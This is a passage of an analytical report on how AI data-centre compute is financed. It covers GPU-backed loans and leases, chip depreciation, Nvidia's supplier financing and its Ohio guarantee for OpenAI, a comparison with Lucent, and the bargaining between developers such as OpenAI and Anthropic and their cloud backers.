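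The rate is lower because CoreWeave pledges the chips and the income from a contract with Meta, and borrows through a separate entity. CoreWeave will use the money to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, and will repay it gradually over six years. Investors placed more than $8 billion of orders in early December (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026)).

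Meta's good credit wouldn't protect lenders if CoreWeave opened a site late or ran it badly. Under CoreWeave's published contracts, a customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*).

In *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that the seven earlier loans have interest margins of 2.25 to 13 percentage points over the benchmark rate. They cover at most 60% to 90% of the cost of the equipment, so CoreWeave has to find the rest elsewhere. Two of the older loans tie repayments partly to customer contracts, which must be expected to bring in at least $1.40 for every dollar of principal and interest still due.

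CoreWeave borrows through separate entities but guarantees most of the seven loans, so lenders can pursue the parent company if a deal's own cash runs out. Its total debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Only about $8 billion of that was in the entities that hold individual deals, and the rest was at the parent or owed to suppliers. CoreWeave says it won't sell more unsecured bonds at current yields through 2027, and will rely on more chip loans and about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits that it expects within three months.

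### Leasing the chips

In a chip lease, a finance company buys the chips and the developer pays to use them. In January 2026, the American investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion deal of this kind for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In June, Apollo and Blackstone led a $36 billion deal for Anthropic with Broadcom's backing, according to iProUP's *Elon Musk apuesta u$s40.000 millones para consolidar el negocio de IA*.

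SpaceX announced a still larger deal in October. An entity managed by Apollo will buy Nvidia's Rubin chips and related equipment and lease them to SpaceX in batches, starting in the first half of 2027. SpaceX originally put the total at about $40 billion before interest. By late November the deal had closed with $44 billion of debt at yields of 7.66% to 8.36% (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*).

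Each lease lasts up to five and a quarter years. Every quarter, SpaceX pays a twentieth of the batch's cost in advance, plus interest on what it still owes. For a $10 billion batch, that is $500 million a quarter before interest. At 8% a year, the interest would add roughly $2 billion over the lease. SpaceX's payments cover the full cost of the chips, so Apollo's entity doesn't need the chips to have any value at the end. If SpaceX defaulted earlier, the entity would take back the chips and rent or sell them to someone else. Its investors would bear any shortfall first, and then its lenders.

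Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, says the company's AI infrastructure earns back its cost in less than a year (Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*). If that continued, the lease would be very safe, but he didn't say how SpaceX calculates the payback period. The deal also covers only part of what SpaceX needs. Finance.ua puts SpaceX's planned 2027 spending on the Colossus data centres at $278 billion, more than six times the amount of the lease.

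### How the life of a chip changes reported profit

A company that buys chips spreads their cost as an expense over the years it expects them to be useful, which accountants call depreciation. If C is the cost, R the value expected at the end and L the life in years, the usual method gives an annual expense of (C − R)/L. If R is zero, the annual expense for $10 billion of chips is $2.5 billion over four years, or $1.67 billion over six.

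Suppose the chips earn $2.25 billion a year after power, staff and interest. If the company depreciates them over four years, it reports an annual loss of $250 million. Over six years, it reports an annual profit of about $580 million, with the same chips, customers and cash. If it keeps using the chips after year four, the four-year estimate gives higher profits in years five and six because there is no depreciation left to charge. If the chips become useless after four years, a company that assumed six has to write off the remaining $3.33 billion at once.

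A lender needs to know how much it could sell the chips for if the borrower defaulted. The next table shows a hypothetical $8 billion loan against these chips, repaid evenly over six years, assuming that the chips' resale value falls in line with one of the two depreciation schedules.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chip value, four-year life | Chip value, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.67 billion | $7.5 billion | $8.33 billion |
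| 2 | $5.33 billion | $5 billion | $6.67 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 4 | $2.67 billion | $0 | $3.33 billion |
| 5 | $1.33 billion | $0 | $1.67 billion |

If the chips last six years, they are always worth more than the loan. If they last four, their value falls below the loan by the end of year two, and a default after three years would cost the lender $1.5 billion even if it sold the chips at full value. A lender can protect itself with a smaller loan, faster repayments or a customer contract that lasts as long as the debt. Real resale prices also don't fall smoothly, and could drop abruptly when a new generation arrives or if many owners have to sell at the same time.

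### How long accelerators keep their value

The best recent evidence suggests that chips can earn money for longer than four years. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, says customers are signing new contracts for Hopper and Ampere chips at prices 30% to 50% above the original ones, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*. Nvidia launched Ampere, the older of the two, in 2020. Agrawal expects about 130,000 chips to come up for new contracts in 2027 and thinks they could bring in roughly $4 billion a year at current rates. That is about $31,000 per chip, or $3.50 an hour if customers pay for every hour of the year.

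CoreWeave benefits when lenders believe that chips last, and so does Nvidia, which has reported even larger increases for renewed Hopper rentals. Customers also signed these contracts during a severe shortage, and may have accepted old chips because they couldn't get new ones. And a lender can't tell from a high rent today what it could sell the chip for in three years.

Some lenders now rely partly on the value chips will have after customer contracts end. In August CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average only three. If CoreWeave repaid the loan evenly, about two-fifths would still be outstanding when the average contract ended. The lenders charge 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark, compared with 3.25 for the December loan tied to Meta. The extra 2.25 points partly reflect the risk that customers won't renew,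 but also that these customers are less creditworthy than Meta.

A shortage of power could shorten a chip's useful life even if the chip still works. If Rubin racks are as efficient as Nvidia claims, an operator with no spare power might earn more by replacing its old chips than by keeping them. It could sell them to a company with spare power, but that company would be less interested if there were a glut of accelerators. Several new chip plants are due to open around 2028, when borrowers will still owe much of the money they raised against chips in 2026.

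## Financing by chip suppliers and the charge of circularity

Chip suppliers also help pay for their customers' capacity. A supplier earns a margin on the chips its money or credit helps sell, so it may back a customer that a bank would turn down. Critics call these deals circular and suspect they make demand for chips look larger than it is.

### What makes financing circular

In circular financing, a supplier funds or insures a customer that then buys the supplier's goods, directly or indirectly. For example, if Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI rents Nvidia chips from Oracle, some of the money returns to Nvidia through Oracle. If the customer would have bought less without the support, the supplier has in effect paid for part of its own revenue.

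Trade credit, which lets a customer pay some time after delivery, is the most ordinary form of support. Nvidia usually expects payment soon after delivery but gives some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year (Nvidia, 2026). Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July, up 55% from $40.7 billion in April, while quarterly revenue grew by 18%. Five customers owed 70% of the total. Because the longer terms go to companies with good credit, they probably speed up purchases more than they make them possible.

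A supplier that buys a customer's shares has no claim to repayment and can lose what it paid for them. The investment is circular only if the customer needs the money to buy the supplier's goods. A supplier that guarantees a customer's obligations pays nothing unless the customer defaults, but it may then owe far more than it invested.

Suppose a supplier buys $10 billion of a customer's shares and the customer spends all of it on the supplier's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but loses only $2.5 billion in cash if the shares become worthless. Investors who expected that profit to recur could lose much more. If the supplier was already selling every chip it could make, however, another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips. In that case the deal doesn't raise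 the supplier's sales, and the shares cost it the full $10 billion.

### Nvidia's stake in OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of what Nvidia expects to earn from a gigawatt of its Rubin platform. The letter wasn't binding, and the companies didn't sign a contract on those terms.

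Nvidia took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI. *Nvidia's 2026 AI equity portfolio crosses $40B* (2026), citing a CNBC report, lists the stake as Nvidia's largest equity commitment that year as of May. The investment equals 5% of the roughly $600 billion of compute that Nvidia hopes to sell for OpenAI's use through 2030, so it can't fund most of those planned purchases. OpenAI has to get the rest from customers, other investors and lenders, and Nvidia's credit can help it borrow much more than $30 billion.

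### AMD's warrants

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys AMD chips, from the first gigawatt to the sixth. AMD's share price also has to rise, reaching $600 for the last stage. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them.

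The warrants work more like a rebate than a loan. OpenAI gets nothing until chips are in place, and AMD has no debt to write off if OpenAI fails. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost because their stake in the company shrinks. The arrangement is still partly circular, because if investors bid up AMD's shares in expectation of OpenAI's orders, OpenAI can sell its AMD shares to help pay for those orders. That source of money would shrink in a slump, when OpenAI would probably need it most.

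AMD's planned $5 billion investment in Anthropic is closer to the usual pattern of a supplier funding its customer.

### Nvidia's support for neoclouds

Nvidia gives neoclouds several kinds of support at once. Its May 2026 deal with IREN, a former bitcoin miner, combined a $3.4 billion cloud contract with warrants for Nvidia to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70. Here the supplier receives the warrants, so Nvidia benefits if its support makes IREN more valuable.

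Nvidia introduced a broader scheme that summer. Neoclouds buy its equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent the capacity they can't sell, typically for six years. The neoclouds can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers rent the machines, and Nvidia may receive a share of the rent. Colette Kress explained that Nvidia also earns revenue on the initial equipment sale, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia could therefore report a sale now and later become the main user of the same chips.

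That is unlikely while compute is scarce. SemiAnalysis knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals in 2026, and some wanted the whole contract value in advance. In a glut, many neoclouds could turn to Nvidia at the same time.

The amounts below are what Nvidia disclosed in August 2026.

| Nvidia's support | Amount | When Nvidia would lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and other equity | $99 billion held, $25 billion promised | The companies lose value |
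| Agreements to rent unsold cloud capacity | $36 billion | Neoclouds can't sell the capacity and Nvidia has no use for it |
| Data-centre leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | Nvidia can't pass the leases on |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | up to $3.5 billion | A neocloud defaults |
| Guarantees for the Ohio campus | up to $105 billion | OpenAI defaults and a new tenant or buyer pays too little |

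These amounts don't add up to a single measure of risk. Nvidia has already paid for most of the equity, and some of it is in companies that aren't customers. The guarantee figures are upper limits on payments it may never make.

### The Ohio guarantee

OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, accounts for 97% of Nvidia's guarantees. SB Energy will lease nine buildings with 4.25 gigawatts of IT power to an OpenAI affiliate. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports a ten-year lease, but Nvidia's filing lists a 20-year term. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which SoftBank and OpenAI already partly own.

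Nvidia had considered a much larger role. In July it was discussing a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion to finance chips for the campus, according to Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026). State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia reduced the guarantee after investors raised concerns.

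In return for the guarantee, the campus will host only Nvidia systems, with limited exceptions that Nvidia hasn't published. In the form of contract that Nvidia filed, the landlord agrees to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provides the guarantee.

The part of the guarantee covering each building takes effect when that building's lease starts, but Nvidia owes no shortfall payment until the building is ready for service. After that, OpenAI would trigger the guarantee if it became insolvent and defaulted on a lease, or if it failed to make the required payments, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026), which summarizes Nvidia's Form 8-K (a notice to investors of a major event).

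Nvidia can then take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It can also postpone the choice for up to a year while paying certain project costs. OpenAI has to reimburse whatever Nvidia pays SB Energy.

The guarantee on each lease lasts at most 20 years. It ends sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease under its terms or obtains a satisfactory credit rating, or if other customary conditions are met. State of AI concludes that the guarantee in effect substitutes for a credit rating. That fits lenders' earlier preference for having Oracle, not OpenAI, on the lease.

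### Whether Nvidia guarantees the rent

Press accounts differ on what Nvidia promised. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, an early version of a Reuters story, described a guarantee of up to $105 billion in lease payments. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, wrote that the guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent.

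The filed contract supports Dina's account more than CNA's, though it doesn't entirely exclude rent. If OpenAI misses a rent payment, that triggers the guarantee, and Nvidia normally owes the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or buyer. Nvidia doesn't promise to pay each month's missed rent. The guaranteed value consists of data centre, power and transmission costs.

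However, Nvidia also describes its obligation as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments". It becomes responsible for the rent if it takes over the lease, and it must cover specified costs while it postpones its choice. Nvidia could end up paying rent, but mainly because it preferred that to paying the shortfall. Nvidia removed the exact formula for the shortfall from the public version of the contract, so outsiders can't tell how unpaid rent would affect the amount.

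### What a default would cost Nvidia

Nvidia owes the guaranteed value of a lease minus the amount recovered, or nothing if the amount recovered is larger. For example, if the guaranteed value is $20 billion and a new tenant's lease brings in $12 billion, Nvidia owes $8 billion.

OpenAI would have to repay the $8 billion, but State of AI points out that OpenAI would owe this money only after failing to pay its rent. The promise still has value, because OpenAI might miss a payment during a dispute or a temporary cash shortage and be able to repay later. Even in a bankruptcy, Nvidia might recover part of its claim. If it recovered a quarter, its final loss would be $6 billion.

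The $105 billion cap averages about $12 billion for each of the nine buildings, or $25 billion per gigawatt. That is surprisingly high, because Jensen Huang's price of $50 billion for a complete gigawatt left less than $10 billion for everything that Nvidia doesn't supply. The guaranteed value may include years of power contracts as well as construction, or Huang may have understated the cost of the site by using round numbers.

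If OpenAI defaulted on all nine leases, and their guaranteed value equalled the cap, Nvidia would owe $21 billion after a recovery of 80% and $73.5 billion after a recovery of 30%. The recovery would depend heavily on the cause of the default. A rival that had taken OpenAI's customers might want the campus, but if demand for AI had collapsed, hardly anyone would want a 4.25-gigawatt campus in rural Ohio. State of AI adds that no AI campus of this size has ever needed a second tenant, so there is no market price for one. Nvidia's exposure should decline as OpenAI pays its rent.

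### The $500 billion financing platforms

A week before the Ohio announcement, Nvidia presented another way to finance its customers. It had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. That would pay for 10 complete gigawatts at $50 billion each. The $500 billion is a target, and Nvidia warns that the memorandums may not lead to final agreements.

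Under the plan, the six institutions would assess each project and provide the funding, and Nvidia could guarantee part of the value of particular projects. State of AI reports that Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw this as a move away from supplier financing, while traders at Wells Fargo thought Nvidia would still be involved. The Ohio guarantee supports the traders' view.

Outside lenders can provide a check on circular financing, because the risk of losing their money gives them a reason to reject projects without enough real customers. Nvidia weakens that check whenever it provides a guarantee, because the lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit instead of judging the project.

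### Whether the deals overstate demand

Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, asks whether the investment or the revenue came first. If Nvidia's support creates the orders, its sales are a poor guide to what AI users will pay for. OpenAI's purchases are large enough to make this a serious concern. Nvidia estimates that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one "AI research and deployment company" renting from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in the same words.

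In Nvidia's post on the Ohio campus, Huang answers the charge of circularity with "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." This answers only part of the objection. Critics want to know whose credit made the lease possible, and the landlord wouldn't have signed without Nvidia's. Huang's better argument is that many companies can use Nvidia's chips, so another tenant could take over the site. He compares Nvidia's guarantee to its practice of reserving scarce parts for its products in advance.

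Huang also argues that demand has broadened. In August, Nvidia (2026) quoted him as saying that a single laboratory had driven the buildout a year earlier and that there were now many new ones. Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 45% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter, and sales to them had grown by 138% in a year. Estrada (2026) called that quarter's results the toughest rebuttal yet to people who see an AI bubble. But the customers other than hyperscalers include the neoclouds that Nvidia funds and guarantees, so the growth in sales to them doesn't show whether demand would have broadened without Nvidia's support.

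The chip shortage is stronger evidence that Nvidia's current sales are real. If Nvidia can't fill all its orders, an order it has financed mostly takes chips from another buyer and adds little to total revenue. The shortage is much weaker support for sales forecasts. The Ohio campus opens from 2028, when several new chip plants are also due to start, and by then Nvidia may need customers that can't buy without its help.

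In the long run, the answer to the charge of circularity depends on how much AI companies earn from customers that Nvidia doesn't fund. Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter shows that people and businesses will pay a great deal for AI, though Anthropic also relies heavily on chips from Google and Amazon. OpenAI expects to need investors' money for several more years. That money can pay its bills, but it doesn't show that users value the compute enough to cover its cost.

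A fair count of a neocloud's outside revenue also has to exclude what Nvidia pays it. Nvidia has committed $29 billion to rent cloud capacity for its own research, in addition to the $36 billion for capacity that neoclouds may fail to sell. Nvidia has real uses for some of this capacity, but the revenue of a neocloud with Nvidia as its main customer would be little evidence of demand from anyone else.

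### How a failure could spread

Nvidia could lose on all its forms of support at once. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose its stake and future chip sales, and it might have to pay under the Ohio guarantee. If other AI companies were also in trouble, neoclouds would find it harder to rent out their machines and would ask Nvidia to take more capacity. Banks call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a lender's exposure to a borrower is largest when the borrower is least able to pay.

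How a slump would hurt Nvidia depends on when it comes. Of the $279 billion Nvidia had promised suppliers by July 2026, about 96% falls due by January 2029, before most of the Ohio buildings open. An early slump would therefore leave Nvidia with unwanted parts, but its Ohio guarantee would still be small. It might try to cancel or delay orders, which would pass some of the loss on to memory makers and foundries. In a slump after 2030, the guarantee could be near its full size.

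Nvidia could probably survive either. It generated $74.4 billion of cash from operations in the six months to July, slightly more than it would owe if OpenAI defaulted on all nine leases and SB Energy recovered only 30%. But that cash comes mostly from AI chip sales, which would also fall in a slump severe enough to empty the Ohio campus.

Nvidia's profits also depend directly on the value of its investments. Gains on shares came to $23.7 billion in those six months, or 17% of its profit before tax, and most were on shares it still held. When the AI companies it has invested in become more valuable, Nvidia reports higher profits, which can make its own shares more attractive. A fall in their value would have the opposite effect.

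### The telecom lenders of 2000

Makers of telephone equipment also financed their customers during the internet boom. By late 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to about 24% of its annual revenue. Nvidia's $108.5 billion of guarantees equal 28% of its annualized July-quarter revenue. Relative to sales, Nvidia's support is at least as large as Lucent's was, even excluding its shareholdings and rental agreements.

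Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a young telephone and internet company, show how such financing can go wrong. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, but in 2001 it refused to provide more money, and Winstar went bankrupt. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment early so that Lucent could report higher sales. The court ordered Lucent to return about $188 million. Many other young telecom companies failed in the same years, and Lucent's revenue fell to $8.5 billion by 2003, partly because it had spun off some of its businesses.

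Nvidia is in a much stronger position than Lucent was. Lucent's operations produced very little cash even before the crash, whereas Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit. Lucent lent money while its customers were still building their networks, but Nvidia's Ohio guarantee starts only as each building is ready. Telecom companies also laid far more fibre than they used, while customers in 2026 are paying higher rents even for old accelerators.

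Two other differences make Nvidia's position riskier than Lucent's. Almost all of Nvidia's guarantees depend on OpenAI, whereas Lucent spread its support over many customers. Nvidia's guarantees can also last 20 years, during which demand and the technology may change completely.

### Telling harmful deals from ordinary ones

The Winstar case and the Ohio contract suggest five questions to ask about a supplier's support for a customer.

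| Question | Ordinary support | Warning sign | Ohio campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the customer buy without it? | Yes, perhaps somewhat later | No other company will finance the purchase | The landlord required the guarantee |
| Who pays for the output? | Customers the supplier doesn't fund | Mainly the supplier or its investors | Unknown before 2028 |
| Does the customer need the goods yet? | It soon puts them to use | They sit idle, or orders bunch at the end of a quarter | Guarantee starts when a building is ready |
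| Could the supplier bear the loss in a slump? | Yes, from its other business | The same slump would ruin that business | Probably, but chip sales would fall too |
| Can investors see the terms? | Amounts, triggers and limits are public | The supplier hides the support or its cost | Cap and triggers are public; the formula isn't |

A deal with one warning sign isn't necessarily harmful. Many sound projects need a guarantee because the customer is a young company, and the supplier may understand the customer's business better than a bank does. A deal is more worrying when the customer couldn't buy without support and also has too little outside revenue to pay later. The supplier then has to keep funding the customer or accept the loss, as Lucent did with Winstar.

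On these questions, the Ohio deal is riskier than ordinary trade credit but safer than Lucent's loans to Winstar. If OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, Nvidia's guarantee will end and the landlord will depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. If Nvidia uses its option to support the other 3.75 gigawatts while OpenAI still lacks that rating, more of Nvidia's future sales will depend on Nvidia's own credit.

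## Bargaining between AI developers and their backers

Backers, the companies or funds that give a developer money, compute or credit support, usually want equity, business or rights in exchange. In return for its guarantee in Ohio, for example, Nvidia will have almost all of the campus's systems be its own. How much backers can get depends largely on what alternatives each side has. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for more than five years and gave up that position in stages as OpenAI found other suppliers. Anthropic has bought from several competing suppliers and kept voting control, but it has promised those suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

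### How outside options affect the price

An outside option is the best a party can do if a negotiation fails. Suppose some capacity would earn a developer $10 billion and cost a supplier $4 billion to build and run, so a deal creates a gain of $6 billion. If neither side has an alternative and they split the gain evenly, the price is $7 billion and each side gains $3 billion.

Now suppose a second supplier offers the same capacity for $5 billion, but moving the developer's models to its chips would cost another $1 billion. The developer can then make $4 billion without the first supplier, which leaves only $2 billion to bargain over. An even split gives the developer $5 billion in total and the first supplier $1 billion. The developer is $2 billion better off even though it buys nothing from the second supplier.

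In a shortage, the supplier is the side with an alternative. If it could make a $4 billion profit by renting the same capacity to someone else, it would not accept a smaller profit from the developer.

| Situation | Developer's outside option | Supplier's outside option | Price | Developer's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternatives | $0 | $0 | $7 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
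| Second supplier | $4 billion | $0 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Shortage, with another customer waiting | $0 | $4 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |

If V is the value to the developer, C the supplier's cost, and D and S the values of the developer's and supplier's outside options, then splitting the gains from a deal evenly gives a price of C + S + (V − C − D − S)/2. If D + S is greater than V − C, the two sides do better apart and there is no deal. The even split is a convenient assumption, and a party in a hurry usually gets less than half.

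### Hold-up after the money is spent

One side loses bargaining power once it has made an investment it can't recover. Suppose the supplier has spent $3 billion of its $4 billion in costs on a building and chips, and would save only the last $1 billion by shutting down. A developer with the $4 billion alternative asks for a new price. The gain left to bargain over is $10 billion − $1 billion − $4 billion, or $5 billion, and an even split gives a price of $3.5 billion. The supplier accepts because this more than covers its remaining costs, but it loses $500 million on the project as a whole.

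Economists call it hold-up when one party uses its partner's sunk investment or lack of alternatives to extract better terms later. A supplier that expects hold-up won't build without a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. The supplier's risk is lower if other customers are waiting and highest if only one customer can use what it has built.

Developers face the same danger. A developer that has tuned its models to one family of chips, and promised customers a service that runs on them, may have to accept a higher price when it renews its compute contract.

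### What each side asks for

Most of the terms in these deals either protect an investment or change somebody's outside options.

| Term | Who wants it | What it achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Backer | A share of the developer's growth | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI |
| Exclusivity | Backer | The developer can't turn to rivals | OpenAI's use of Azure from 2019 |
| Revenue share | Backer | Income before the developer makes a profit | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft until 2030 |
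| Model access | Backer | Products built on the developer's models | Microsoft's licence until 2032 |
| Minimum spending | Backer | Protection for new data centres | Anthropic's $110 billion with Amazon |
| Governance rights | Backer | Information about decisions, or a say in them | Microsoft's former observer on OpenAI's board |
| Capacity | Developer | Enough compute by a certain date | Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 |
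| Price | Developer | Cheaper compute, sometimes through shares | AMD's warrants for OpenAI |
| Priority | Developer | Capacity that other customers can't take | Amazon's Rainier campus for Anthropic |
| Freedom to buy elsewhere | Developer | Better outside options | OpenAI's release from exclusivity |

Either side can concede one of these terms in return for another. A developer with little cash may offer equity or access to its models in exchange for capacity, and a supplier may drop exclusivity in return for a large minimum order.

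### How Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The companies announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider, and that they would build supercomputers together. Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for turning its technology into products.

OpenAI mainly lacked money at that time, and it had no popular product. It had created a profit-making arm four months earlier because donations couldn't pay for the compute it expected to need. Microsoft had both money and data centres, so OpenAI agreed to buy compute only from Microsoft. Microsoft took a considerable risk, since very few people expected language models to become a large business.

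Microsoft increased its investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, and remained its exclusive cloud provider. Its total commitment was about $13 billion, much of which OpenAI spent on Azure. By then OpenAI needed far more compute, and relying on one provider became a greater disadvantage. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI employees complained that Microsoft wasn't supplying enough compute, and that some said Microsoft would be to blame if a rival reached human-level AI first.

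The shortage of computing capacity in these years gave Microsoft power over OpenAI, which couldn't easily move to another cloud company. But it also made exclusivity a burden for Microsoft, which had to keep finding more capacity for OpenAI while other customers waited. In June 2024 the companies arranged for OpenAI to use Oracle's data centres as an extension of Azure. Microsoft formally kept its exclusive position, although some of the machines belonged to Oracle, a competitor.

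### From exclusivity to a right of first refusal

In January 2025, on the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to Azure, and its API remained exclusive to Azure.

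A right of first refusal can weaken a customer's outside options even if its holder never uses it. Another cloud company may make a poor offer, or none, if it could spend months planning a site and negotiating a price only to lose the order to Microsoft. Microsoft's right doesn't seem to have held OpenAI back much, since OpenAI agreed to the very large Oracle contract the same year.

Microsoft apparently didn't want all of OpenAI's business. In March 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned plans for about 2 gigawatts of data centres in the United States and Europe, largely because it had decided not to support additional OpenAI training. OpenAI gained the freedom to look for capacity, and Microsoft avoided building very expensive sites for a single loss-making customer. (Oracle took on much of that risk instead.)

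### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI then wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's agreement. SoftBank had the right to shrink a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI didn't complete the change by the end of 2025. The need for its consent before that deadline gave Microsoft leverage that had little to do with chips.

Microsoft and OpenAI published their new terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal but kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its exclusive rights, and Azure's exclusivity for the API, would last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work. A panel of independent experts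 would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI.

OpenAI's order from Microsoft was about 19 times the total Microsoft had promised to invest in it. In return, OpenAI gained the freedom to buy computing capacity elsewhere, while Microsoft secured a large share of OpenAI's future spending without having to meet all of its needs. The scarcity of capacity helped both companies. Microsoft could expect to fill its data centres with other customers if OpenAI left, and OpenAI could offer its orders to Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. A week after the Microsoft deal, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

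### The amendment of April 2026

The remaining exclusivity concerned where OpenAI could sell its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that Microsoft feared OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon Web Services (AWS) would break the Azure contract, and that this led to the next negotiation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* suggests that the alternative was a legal fight over the Amazon deal. Altman and Microsoft's Nadella reportedly settled the matter themselves.

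WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) reports that the two companies changed their agreement only six months after the previous one. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company, though its products still appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive and no longer depends on AGI. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a fifth of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue as before, but only until 2030 and up to a fixed total.

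OpenAI gained more from the amendment, since many large companies keep their data on AWS or Google Cloud and would rather not move it to use a model. But Microsoft got guaranteed payments in place of terms that could have ended at any time if experts confirmed AGI. It also kept its stake in OpenAI, so part of what OpenAI earns through Amazon still reaches Microsoft's shareholders. And exclusivity had become less valuable to Microsoft because it couldn't serve all of its own cloud customers.

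Over seven years, OpenAI reduced Microsoft's exclusive rights while placing larger orders with it. OpenAI could do this because the revenue prospects created by ChatGPT attracted other suppliers.

### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic began with a better bargaining position than OpenAI had in 2019 because both Google and Amazon wanted to back it. Both invested in Anthropic and sold it compute, but neither obtained the exclusivity that Microsoft had with OpenAI. In November 2025, when Anthropic made its first large Azure order, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

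Anthropic's largest orders are for Google's TPUs. In April 2026 it agreed with Google and Broadcom to take several gigawatts of TPU capacity, with about 3.5 gigawatts coming through Broadcom from 2027, as InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* also records. Broadcom told its investors that Anthropic's use of this capacity would depend on its continued commercial success, so the deal was less firm than the headline figure suggested.

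The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counts 14.8 gigawatts of deals starting in October 2025 and attributes the rush to unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. This capacity is contracted for the coming years and is several times what Anthropic expected to have running in 2026. Google and AWS, which also sell models of their own, account for 11 of those gigawatts, or almost three-quarters, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), which adds that Anthropic had reserved another 1 or 2 gigawatts earlier.

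The October prospectus describes the individual contracts in more detail. The amounts below come from the Tom's Hardware summary, except for the Google commitment, which Rijo found had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion a week later.

| Supplier | Main chips | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
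| Google | Google TPUs | About $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
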